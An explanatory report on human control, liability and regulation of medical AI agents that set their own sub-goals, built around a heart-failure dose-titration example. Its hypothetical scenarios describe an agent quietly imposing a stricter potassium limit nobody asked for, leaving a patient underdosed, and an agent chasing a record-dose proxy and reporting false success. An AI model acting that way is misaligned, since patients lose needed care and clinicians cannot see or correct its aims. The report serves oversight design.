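# Trust and human control over medical AI agents that set their own sub-goals and adapt in real time

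## What is a goal-setting medical AI agent, and what does it decide for itself?

A medical AI agent is an AI system that works toward a clinical goal over several steps, using tools and records, and chooses its next step based on what it finds. People give it the goal, such as bringing a patient's heart-failure drugs to the right dose. The agent works out much of the plan and changes it when a blood test or home blood-pressure reading differs from the expected result.

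Computers have advised clinicians for decades. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes a progression from rule-based programs, which raised an alert under fixed conditions, to machine-learning models that produced risk scores, and then to systems that combine text, images and laboratory data. Most of these give one output, and a clinician does whatever comes next. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, made it practical for software to take several steps in a row, because a model that can read a record and write a request can also call other software, read the reply and write another request. Physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* described the change as moving from consulting a tool to delegating part of a workflow.

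The questions about trust and control come from that delegation. A clinician always reviews an alert before it affects the patient, but an agent makes many small decisions, such as what to look up and whether to wait, before any clinician looks at the case.

### Goals, sub-goals and tools

The goal is the outcome that people assign to the agent. A sub-goal is an intermediate aim that the agent sets for itself, such as getting a current potassium result before changing a dose. A tool is a piece of software the agent can call, such as a record search, a laboratory order form or a messaging system. An agent's tools limit what it can do, so an agent with no ordering tool can only ask somebody else to order the test.

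People in the field disagree about which systems count as agents. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States. Developers tended to define an agent by planning, memory and tool use. People on the clinical side described something narrower, closer to automating a workflow whose steps people already know. A few interviewees refused to call current products agents because most do a single task. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, reviewed 557 studies and counted a system, regardless of its label, only if it pursued a goal through a multistep task and had at least one working mechanism such as planning, tool use, memory or revision after feedback.

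Human supervision is not part of the definition. In a short review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) treats oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a capability of the agent. A system can therefore plan very well and still be allowed to do almost nothing on its own.

In this report, an agent decides a step when no person fixed that step in advance. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, point out that philosophers usually tie agency to acting intentionally and dispute whether acting intentionally requires mental states. Questions of clinical control do not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

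The agent works in a cycle. It observes (reads the record and new data), plans (breaks the goal into steps), acts (calls a tool), compares the result with the expected one, and then replans or continues. Dinc and Ardic group the same functions into planning, action, reflection and memory, with memory carrying context from one round to the next.

*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, an agent that the US company AnsibleHealth built to sort home readings of blood pressure, oxygen level and weight by urgency. Sentinel had 21 tools. In each of 500 runs it fetched five basics, including the diagnoses, medications and past readings, and chose what else to look up. It searched the clinical notes in 62% of runs and opened the details of earlier phone calls in half. It made between 6 and 24 tool calls per reading, averaging 14.2 for readings it classed as emergencies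 and 8.7 for those it classed as no issue. The company's staff had fixed the four urgency levels and their response times (an hour for an emergency, a day for an urgent case). They had also told the agent not to escalate merely because a chronic disease had long been out of control.

The agent's assessment can vary even when the data are identical. Kim and colleagues had the agent assess each of 100 readings five times, and all five runs agreed on 83 of them. For the other 17, the urgency it assigned varied between runs.

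### A heart-failure patient

The example from here on is heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. Four classes of drug lower the risk of death and hospital admission: a drug that relaxes the blood vessels (sacubitril/valsartan or an older related drug), a beta-blocker, a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist such as spironolactone, and an SGLT2 inhibitor. Under the guidelines, clinicians should start all four quickly and then raise the doses to a target, or to the most the patient tolerates (Gori, Barisone and colleagues, 2026, *Nurse led titration of guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure*). Each increase requires new checks, because the drugs can lower blood pressure, strain the kidneys or raise potassium to a dangerous level.

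Most patients do not reach the target dose. Gori and colleagues cite a study, EVOLUTION HF, in which 28.2% of patients starting sacubitril/valsartan reached it within 12 months, as did 7.2% of those starting a beta-blocker and 5.1% of those starting a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist. They attribute this to limited capacity for follow-up and clinicians' habit of leaving a stable prescription alone. Adjusting doses is an obvious candidate for an agent because the work is repetitive, governed by many rules and easy to postpone.

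Suppose a cardiologist tells an agent to safely bring a 70-year-old woman's four drugs to their target doses, or the highest doses she tolerates, over 12 weeks. The clinic adopts limits from Gori and colleagues' protocol, which allow a dose increase only if systolic pressure is above 100 mmHg, potassium is below 5.5 mmol/L and kidney filtration is above 30 mL/min. The agent can read the record, order blood tests from a list, message the patient, alert a nurse and prepare dose changes.

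In week three, the patient is due for an increase in her sacubitril/valsartan dose. She started spironolactone ten days earlier, and both drugs can raise potassium. The agent finds no potassium result since then and orders a test. The result is 5.3, up from 4.6 a month before, so the agent postpones the dose increase for a week and schedules a second test. Her home blood pressure cuff has sent no readings for three days, so the agent messages her to ask for one. She sends 96/58 and says she feels dizzy, and the agent alerts the heart-failure nurse.

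| Step | What people had fixed | What the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Order a potassium test | The goal, and permission to order listed tests | That the missing result mattered now and had to come before the dose increase |
| Delay the dose increase | The potassium limit of 5.5 | To wait at 5.3 because the value was climbing, and to wait a week |
| Chase the missed reading | Permission to message the patient | That three days of silence was too long |
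| Alert a nurse | A rule that dizziness with low pressure goes to a nurse | What to put in the alert and what to leave out |

The delay was the agent's own decision, because the clinic's rule allowed the increase at a potassium of 5.3. If the potassium had been 5.7, the rule would have stopped the increase and left the agent nothing to decide. Both cases may look the same in the record, as an unchanged dose. One cautious week does little harm, but many in a row would leave this patient on too little medicine, as most heart-failure patients already are.

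The limits are human choices, and clinicians do not all make the same ones. In *TELEMETRIC-HF*, a pilot trial of rapid dose increases, the investigators withheld an increase when systolic pressure fell below 90 or the patient had symptoms of low pressure. A patient with a reading of 95 and no symptoms could go up a dose in that trial but not under Gori and colleagues' protocol. Timing varies too. *How to Optimize Goal-Directed Medical Therapy (GDMT) in Patients with Heart Failure* reports that US guidelines call for blood tests one week and one month after a change in a drug like spironolactone, while Gori and colleagues plan laboratory checks two and four weeks after discharge. The word "safely" in the cardiologist's instruction means little until somebody writes down numbers like these, and the agent decides for itself what "safely" means in any situation the numbers don't cover.

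### Three things that go by the name of adaptation

The most familiar kind of adaptation is replanning within a case, as in the example, where the agent changes its next step within minutes of receiving a potassium result. Human control depends on whether the new step stays within what people allowed and whether someone could stop it before it reached the patient.

An agent can also adjust to one patient over weeks. For example, it might record that a woman's blood pressure drops for two days after every dose increase, and start waiting three weeks between changes instead of the planned two. This changes only the agent's stored notes about her, not the underlying model. Dinc and Ardic suggest something similar for warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular tests, where a monitoring agent could recognize that one patient's repeated low results probably mean missed tablets. A reviewer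 could approve each small adjustment without noticing that together they may amount to a treatment plan nobody chose. A wrong entry, such as "does not tolerate higher doses", would affect every later choice. Control therefore depends on whether clinicians can read and correct what the agent has stored about a patient.

Both are real-time adaptation, in which the agent changes its plan or actions in response to new data during care. Updating the model, by contrast, changes the agent for everyone at once. Sentinel ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. If AnsibleHealth replaced it with a newer model, the agent might weigh the same reading differently for every patient, and nothing in their charts would show why. An update therefore raises the questions of whether evidence from the old version still applies and who may authorize the switch. Dinc and Ardic warn that continuous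 adaptation without oversight makes results harder to reproduce and accountability harder to trace. They want whatever an agent learns from its own performance to go through logged, predefined update policies. A nurse who knows the patient might well catch a bad change of plan, but she can't tell from one bedside that an update has shifted the agent's threshold for calling her.

### Five levels of authority

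Discussions of oversight usually start with the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches, samples or reviews its actions and can step in. A diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) adds a third category, human out of the loop, in which the AI acts and no one reviews its actions.

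*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) sets out a finer scale, from A0 to A4. The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorizes it for the particular case. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the heart-failure agent.

| Level | Who sets the action in motion | The heart-failure agent at this level |
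|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Nobody; the system only informs | Puts potassium, pressure and current doses on one page |
| A1, advisory decision support | A clinician, who decides and enters the order | Recommends waiting a week; the cardiologist writes any order herself |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | A clinician, who releases an order the agent prepared | Fills in the new prescription and holds it until the cardiologist signs |
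| A3, bounded delegated action | The agent, inside set limits | Orders the potassium test, or raises a dose one step when all values are within limits |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | The agent, across a changing course of care | Runs the 12 weeks, reordering drugs and revising the schedule as the patient changes |

Liu and Liu identify two transitions on this scale. Between A1 and A2, the system begins to produce outputs that are ready to execute. The cardiologist now releases the order instead of composing it, and signing a finished prescription takes less thought than writing one. Between A2 and A3, case-by-case authorization ends. They ask that authorization at A2 be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A cardiologist who clears forty prepared prescriptions with one click has arguably authorized none of them in that sense, and a workflow that the hospital classifies as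 A2 is then operating at A3.

Medicine drew a similar distinction for people before it drew one for software. Gori and colleagues describe two ways in which an Italian nurse may adjust heart-failure drugs. In the first, which is close to A3, the physician writes a detailed prescription beforehand, with doses and timing, and the nurse follows it and calls the physician if anything falls outside it. In the second, which is close to A2, the nurse and cardiologist confer each time a change is made and sign a joint report.

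The level applies to a task within its workflow, so the same product can operate at several levels in one afternoon. The heart-failure agent might order potassium tests at A3 and prepare dose changes at A2, while its summary page for the clinic visit is A0. At another hospital, where a nurse must release every laboratory order, the same software would order potassium tests at A2. The level can even differ between patients. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and co-authors, 2025) proposes that an AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and only advise on the rest. A hospital therefore needs to know which actions a product takes without asking, for whom, and in what setting, and a statement that the product "is A3" leaves this out. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

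But authority to execute is only part of an agent's influence. If the heart-failure agent runs strictly at A2, the cardiologist signs every order, but she is never asked to approve the week's delay because the delay involves no order. Nor would she be asked about a potassium test that the agent failed to propose. Approval before action covers only what the agent proposes to do, and an agent that sets its own sub-goals also determines what the cardiologist is never asked about. Liu and Liu sensibly record "decision influence" as a separate feature of a configuration, but a hospital that looks only at the level will miss it.

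### What is in use in late 2026

Interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe the state of medical AI agents at the end of 2025. Nearly every participant said that deployed systems needed continuing human oversight, especially in diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One researcher called current systems "0% autonomous". The uses that worked were note-taking, billing, scheduling, asking insurers to approve treatment, and decision support that a clinician reviewed. One interviewee described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still checked the settings before they took effect.

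The study covers only what its twenty informed participants knew of, so it may have missed some software that hospitals use. The researchers spoke to people in one country between August and December 2025 and found some of them by referral. Only two participants, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, were clinical end users, and many of the others were researchers and developers. The study's unqualified claim that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings was probably too strong even then. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an opinion article skeptical of autonomous medicine, mentions ChestLink, a chest X-ray system certified in Europe that reports on normal-looking images without a radiologist. However, ChestLink does a single fixed task and sets no sub-goals.

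Some deployments since then let agents do more on their own, mostly in administrative work. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centers, describes a tool from the records company Epic that queries clinical data on its own and pre-fills order sets. Other agents send requests to insurers without being prompted, and some inbox tools can answer patients directly, depending on how the hospital configures them. Filling in an order set is A2 as long as a clinician must release it. Sending a reply without human review is A3, and the reply can contain medical advice. Utah has gone further with a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions.

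Sentinel is harder to classify. Kim and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes it, describe it as deployed in patient care, but their results come from an offline test on past readings. Judged against the majority vote of clinicians, the agent caught 23 of 24 emergencies and 92 of the 104 readings that called for action within a day. People still make the phone call when it raises an alarm. But if nobody checks a reading it marks as no issue, that mark is a delegated decision, whatever the product's description says about supervision.

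The 2025 finding largely holds for decisions about treatment. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* still describes current agent deployments as substantially supervised by humans and places broader delegation in the medium to longer term. Research is not far ahead of practice either. Fan and colleagues, whose search reached July 2026, found mostly public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert panels, and Ardic found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

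An agent that does the full job in the running example, adjusting heart-failure drugs on its own authority, is still in development. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, is funding this work through its ADVOCATE program. One of the funded companies, Atman Health, plans to begin with a single-center study in shadow mode, according to Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*. In shadow mode, an agent works on real cases while clinicians still make the decisions.

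## What does it mean for a clinician to be in control of an agent, and who answers for harm?

Once an agent adjusts drugs for real patients, a clinic needs to know whether anyone controls it and who answers if a patient comes to harm. Naming a supervisor may not settle either question. The cardiologist in the heart-failure example supervises the agent, signs its orders and can switch it off, but she didn't choose to hold the dose at a potassium of 5.3, and she may never learn that the agent made that choice.

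Arms-control campaigners faced the question of human control before clinicians did. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. Governments and scholars adopted the phrase without agreeing on what engineers or commanders had to do to achieve it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to provide a theory. They focus mainly on weapons and self-driving cars, but they argue that control matters wherever lives are at stake, including in health care.

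### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see good reason to help someone in the street but be unable to leave the house, so his conduct doesn't respond to his reasons. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and they derive two conditions for controlling it.

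They call one condition tracking, which requires the system's behavior to vary with the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. Under this counterfactual test, which they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, a system that did the right thing must also be one that would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. A husky photographed in snow would have fooled it.

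The same test applies to the agent's week of delay. A cardiologist would wait at 5.3 because potassium was climbing after a new drug. If the patient had instead been at 5.3 for two years without trouble, the agent should have gone ahead with the increase. If rough handling had damaged the blood sample, which can falsely raise the measured potassium, the agent should have asked for a repeat test before treating the number as a rise. If it would have waited a week in all three cases, merely because spironolactone appears in the recent notes, it got this one right by luck. A clinic can check for this before deployment by giving the agent the same record several times with one fact changed each time.

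Kim and colleagues found that Sentinel's ratings varied from run to run. This raises a related worry, because something other than a clinical reason must have caused the variation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't rule out probabilistic systems, but leave people to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond, depending on its purpose.

The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count. The cardiologist wants the target dose because it lowers the risk of death. The patient, dizzy at a blood pressure of 96/58, may care more about staying on her feet, and the hospital may want fewer calls to its nurses. An agent tuned to reduce calls would still be tracking a human reason, though a bad one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue the wrong ends. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians'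 attitudes to decision-support software, applies the two conditions to medicine and notes that somebody has to establish which norms and values the software should follow. Somebody has to do this for the heart-failure agent before the clinic can test whether it meets the tracking condition.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system underst's what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one in this example meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

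The same gap could open in a heart-failure clinic. Suppose engineers at the agent's developer know that it tends to wait when home readings are missing, but they assume the cardiologist will notice patients whose treatment has stalled. The cardiologist knows she answers for her patients, but she believes the agent raises a dose whenever the rules allow. A patient then spends two months on too little medicine. A complete log of the agent's tool calls would show what happened. Tracing also requires a person who understood beforehand that it could happen and felt obliged to prevent it, because its purpose is as much to prevent harm as to find somebody to blame afterwards.

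The theory is influential but not a settled standard. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the literature, found tracing in 17 of the records it analyzed and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Scholars also disagree about whether control requires a person to decide each case. Liu and Xu hold that people must keep final authority over crucial choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in control without being close to the act in space or time, provided the system tracks the right reasons and someone upstream understands it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains the difference in engineering terms: classical control theory concerns the causal link between operator and machine, while tracking concerns whether the machine's behavior stays aligned with its controllers'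 reasons and goals.

### Control over the goal, the plan, the action and the stop

"In control" can refer to four different things, and a clinician may have some of them without the others.

| What she controls | How she does it in the example | What can still escape her |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Asks for target doses within 12 weeks, reached safely | How the agent trades speed against safety where no number applies |
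| The plan | Reads and corrects the agent's sub-goals and the order of its steps | The whole plan, if she sees only finished proposals |
| Each action | Signs or refuses every prepared order | Orders that the agent never prepared |
| Stopping | Suspends the agent | Effects already under way, and tasks left half done |

Most human oversight focuses on the last two rows. Suppose that after the result of 5.3, the agent sets its own sub-goal of keeping this patient's potassium below 5.0, although nobody asked it to and the clinic's limit is 5.5. Over the following weeks it proposes a small beta-blocker increase, an SGLT2 inhibitor and two repeat blood tests. The cardiologist reads each proposal carefully and signs it. She could refuse any of them or suspend the agent at any time. At week 12 the patient is still on half the target dose of sacubitril/valsartan and the starting dose of spironolactone.

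No single proposal was wrong. The cardiologist might have accepted a potassium of 5.2, or prescribed a potassium binder, a drug that lowers potassium and can allow higher doses. The agent never offered her either option, because both fell outside an aim she didn't know it had. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" falls short of control, partly because a person may be able to influence some parts of a causal chain but not others that matter more morally.

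Showing the clinician the agent's sub-goal would have taken little effort. With a line reading "currently keeping potassium below 5.0; this is holding back two drugs", she could object to the plan. Without it, she would have to infer the plan from what was missing in a series of sensible orders, across perhaps a hundred patients.

Stopping an agent safely is also difficult. A factory robot can usually just be switched off, but stopping a medical agent can leave a patient at risk halfway through treatment. If the cardiologist suspends the agent two days after it arranged a new prescription for spironolactone, the patient keeps taking the drug, and nobody may be following up on the potassium test that the agent had planned for the following week. A workable stop therefore includes giving a list of pending tests, recent changes and unanswered messages to a named person who takes them on.

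### What a clinician needs in order to have control

To control an agent, a clinician needs the authority to change what it is doing. A heart-failure nurse who spots a bad plan but has to find a cardiologist to change it does not control the plan, even if she is the only one who understands it. She also needs information about the agent's aims and what it left undone, and enough time to use that information. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual obstacles for operators: incomplete information, little time to decide, and possible bias from the way the system presents information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that involving a human does not make that human effective when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capability.

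Requiring people to judge a system doesn't give them the ability to do it, although job descriptions are written as if they had it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this point about military commanders, whose procedures may require them to judge a weapon's software, its robustness and its fitness for a particular setting. Similarly, a cardiologist who knows heart failure may have no idea how the agent behaves when a blood pressure cuff stops transmitting.

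Finally, the clinician needs ways to intervene that fit the problem, such as correcting one stored note, pausing one drug, or taking back the care of one patient. If her only choices are to accept the agent's work or shut it off for the whole clinic, she will tolerate many problems before she acts.

Clinicians ask for much the same. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, researchers interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026, by video and for about 30 to 45 minutes each. Participants heard a standard briefing on agentic AI, then answered open questions about workload, autonomy, responsibility and safety. One of the five themes the researchers developed from the transcripts was that meaningful human control depends on how the organization is set up.

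Participants wanted to understand why the system acts, and a nurse added that she needed to know "what I can do if I disagree". They asked for a record they could audit, and for written boundaries stating what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and when a person must step in. They also wanted to be trained and to help design the workflow. One nurse expected that without these, staff would either reject the system or trust it blindly.

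They also doubted that delegation would save as much work as promised. The researchers call the checking and correcting that an agent creates "second-order workload." One nurse expected never to feel finished, because the agent would keep running in the background after her shift. This workload is a practical objection to making a clinician responsible for everything an agent does, because the clinician would need time to supervise it.

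The interviews are better evidence of what professionals will ask for than of what would work. Participants were volunteers, and they mostly described what they expected from agents rather than what they had experienced. The briefing probably shaped some answers too, though the participants themselves drew the distinction between advice and autonomous action.

### The nearest person takes the blame

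The same physicians and nurses expected to remain responsible for work the agent had taken over. One physician said they could not tell a patient, "The AI did it, not me." Physicians spoke mostly about answering for a bad outcome, while nurses spoke about having to notice and deal with the problem. One nurse said an angry patient would come to the staff, not the software.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, Elish argues, a human operator can take the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked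 the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the aircraft to pilots who had little practice flying it manually at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only pilot error leaves out the design and training decisions that put them in that position.

The heart-failure agent could produce a medical version of this. Suppose it prepares an increase in sacubitril/valsartan, and its summary gives the latest potassium level but omits the upward trend. The cardiologist, who has half an hour to clear forty orders before her clinic opens, signs. Four days later the patient arrives in the emergency department with a dangerous heart rhythm. The chart shows her signature and the time she signed, but not the developer's choice of what to put in the summary or the hospital's decision to give her so little time.

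The cardiologist may still deserve some of the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. Before taking the controls, he has a duty to check that the system will let him do what he ought to do, or to have others check it for him. If he skips the check, he is responsible for a later collision because of that omission. If he couldn't have discovered the problem, the engineers, inspectors and others he had to rely on are responsible instead. Designers also have a duty to give operators a system they can inspect. By that standard, the cardiologist failed in her own duty if she ignored the training or approved orders in bulk to get home early, but not if she asked for potassium trends and was told that the display couldn't show them.

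### How liability is divided

Courts ask who must pay, a narrower question than philosophers ask. In the United States, a patient harmed by an agent could sue three parties, each under rules that predate agents.

The clinician faces a malpractice claim, which depends on whether she met the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. She may be negligent if she follows a bad proposal from the agent, and in future perhaps also if she ignores a good one, since Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that the standard of care may come to include the use of AI. For now, there are few precedents on how much checking is enough.

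A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, configuring or monitoring a product. But according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, most academic medical centers designed their governance for AI that gives advice, so their committees can validate an output but have no procedure for a system that carries out a series of steps. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US physicians' organization, tells health systems to establish executive accountability before they do anything else with AI.

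The developer may face a product liability claim for a defective design or an inadequate warning. US courts have not always treated software as a product, which matters because a patient suing over a defective product often doesn't have to prove carelessness. Makers of drugs and devices also have a traditional defense, the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets them meet their duty to warn by warning the physician. The doctrine assumes that a physician stands between the product and the patient. An agent that raises a dose under standing permission (level A3 on Liu and Liu's scale) removes the physician from that position. This should weaken the defense, but no settled body of case law confirms that it will.

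Contracts can change who pays for harm. An indemnification clause obliges one party to cover another's losses, so a vendor with enough bargaining power can pass the cost of a claim to the hospital or medical practice that bought its product. The AMA criticized vendors' use of these clauses in a liability framework released on October 29, 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as covering decisions and actions as well as failures. The AMA is an interested party and was already campaigning in 2023 to limit physicians' liability for using AI (HIT Consultant, 2023). Its proposal nonetheless fits the principle that liability should fall on those able to prevent the harm.

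Agents make that principle hard to apply. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* rates responsibility as relatively clear for tools with one bounded function and harder to assign as workflows grow longer and involve more parties. Several parties contributed to the case of the patient who stayed on half doses for 12 weeks. The developer's model tended to wait, the hospital never set up a list of stalled patients, and the cardiologist didn't ask why progress was slow. If the patient dies of heart failure, her family has to show that higher doses would probably have saved her. That is much harder to prove than the effect of a single wrong prescription, so the law may be least effective against the harm that an over-cautious agent is most likely to cause.

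The European Union has gone further in holding developers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. A court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it was likely. A manufacturer can also remain liable for defects that arise from updates under its control. The new rules cover only products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

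### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit legal statement of what human oversight must involve. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

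Article 14 nearly matches the list of what a clinician needs. It is specific about outputs and about stopping the system, but it never mentions sub-goals. A regulator could read the duty to let people monitor the system's operation as covering them, while a developer could read it as satisfied by a good display of proposed orders and a stop button, both of which the cardiologist with the half-dosed patient had.

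Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it would apply to them from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2, 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where its high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

Under US federal law, the first question is whether the software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI as it relates to medical devices (Minnesota Medical Association, 2026). In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category. To be excluded, software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support or give recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis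 for those recommendations instead of relying primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation, saying it would not enforce device requirements against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

An agent can cross this line into device regulation without any change in its medical reasoning. A message advising the cardiologist to wait a week, with the potassium trend and the relevant guideline beside it, may well fall outside device regulation. A message telling the patient to skip a tablet does not fit the exclusion, because the patient isn't a health professional. A dose change that the agent carries out itself doesn't fit either, because it is no longer a recommendation. Orders prepared for a clinician's signature are harder to classify. They look like recommendations, but the exclusion depends on a real opportunity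 to review the reasons, and the law provides little guidance for a reviewer who has half an hour to check forty orders. The AMA wants the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine according to risk. Separate rules cover updates to a device after it reaches the market.

No federal rule specifically covers clinical agents, and Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that industry groups have been issuing guidance in its absence. Under the AMA's framework for agentic AI, released in October 2026, an agent must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. The framework also includes four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure. It is not binding, but courts and hospitals may look to it when deciding what counts as careful practice.

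It is also in tension with the association's other positions. In June 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist and never make decisions autonomously. In August, the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) made physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and for stepping in when technology fails a particular patient. An agent that has earned authority to raise a dose is making a decision, even if a narrow one. The positions can be reconciled if physicians set the bounds and answer for them while the agent decides within them. Physicians would then be accountable for the bounds, and a signature on each order would no longer be the main evidence of that accountability.

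### Should a person always have a veto?

Requiring a clinician to approve everything an agent does is appealing, but it can limit access to care. If a clinic enrolls 400 patients and each needs eight dose changes over 12 weeks, its clinicians must approve 3,200 changes, or about 53 each working day. At two minutes each, that takes nearly two hours a day. If the clinic doesn't have that time, patients wait, and a shortage of follow-up is already part of the reason so few heart-failure patients reach their target doses. Required approval therefore best serves patients whose clinics have enough staff to review the changes.

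The argument about accuracy is more contentious. According to a perspective in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarized by Advisory Board (2026), autonomous AI may soon outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI, and keeping a human in the loop can make results worse. This can happen even when reviewers are conscientious. Suppose an agent gets 20 of every 1,000 proposed dose increases wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones but also blocks 3% of the good ones. She prevents 10 errors and creates about 29, so the total rises from 20 to 39. If the agent gets 100 wrong instead, the same reviewer prevents 50 errors and creates 27, so the total falls from 100 to 77. In general, a veto reduces the number of mistakes only when *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share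 of good proposals she blocks. This condition becomes harder to meet as the agent improves.

But some mistakes do more harm than others, which a simple count ignores. A needless veto usually delays this patient's treatment by a week, while a wrong dose increase could stop her heart. If a wrong increase is ten times as harmful as a needless veto, the veto reduces total harm even for the agent that errs only 20 times in 1,000, from 200 units to about 129. Whether a veto is worthwhile therefore depends on the stakes of the particular action and on how well reviewers catch errors. Experiments suggest they often do this less well than people assume.

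In reply, the AMA insists that humans must stay in the loop and can't be replaced, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The clinician writing for Advisory Board agrees, and objects that the *JAMA* paper treats medicine as a set of separate cognitive tasks. A physician also weighs what the record leaves out, such as a patient who has stopped eating or a daughter who has moved away. That is a good reason to have a physician who knows the patient, but a weaker reason to require her signature on every order, because a physician clearing a queue of prepared prescriptions has little more information than the agent had.

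Liu and Xu propose a compromise in which routine, low-risk work needs no human decision, while people make the final choice in high-risk operations. The heart-failure agent might then order potassium tests freely but ask before starting spironolactone in a patient with weak kidneys. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would let the clinic drop more of the individual approvals, but only if it could show that the agent responds to the right reasons and name someone who understands how the agent tends to behave and accepts responsibility for that behavior. In the 12-week example, that person would need to know about the agent's potassium limit of 5.0 while there was still time to change it.

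## How can an agent's own sub-goals go wrong?

An agent can choose a bad sub-goal. For example, an agent that aims to keep potassium below 5.0 can hold a patient on half doses for 12 weeks while every order it prepares looks sensible. Agents can also start from a false belief, exceed their permissions, or leave something out of their reports. A safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent the others.

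### Aims that miss the point

An agent has to turn a goal such as "safely reach target doses" into something it can measure, and it may then pursue the measurement instead of the goal. For the heart-failure agent, the easiest measure is the prescribed dose in the record. Suppose the larger tablets make the patient dizzy and she goes back to her old ones without telling anyone. The record still shows the target dose, her blood pressure looks safe because she is taking less, and the agent reports success in week 10. Pharmacy refill data or a phone call would reveal the problem, but an agent that aims only for the target dose in the record has no reason to check either.

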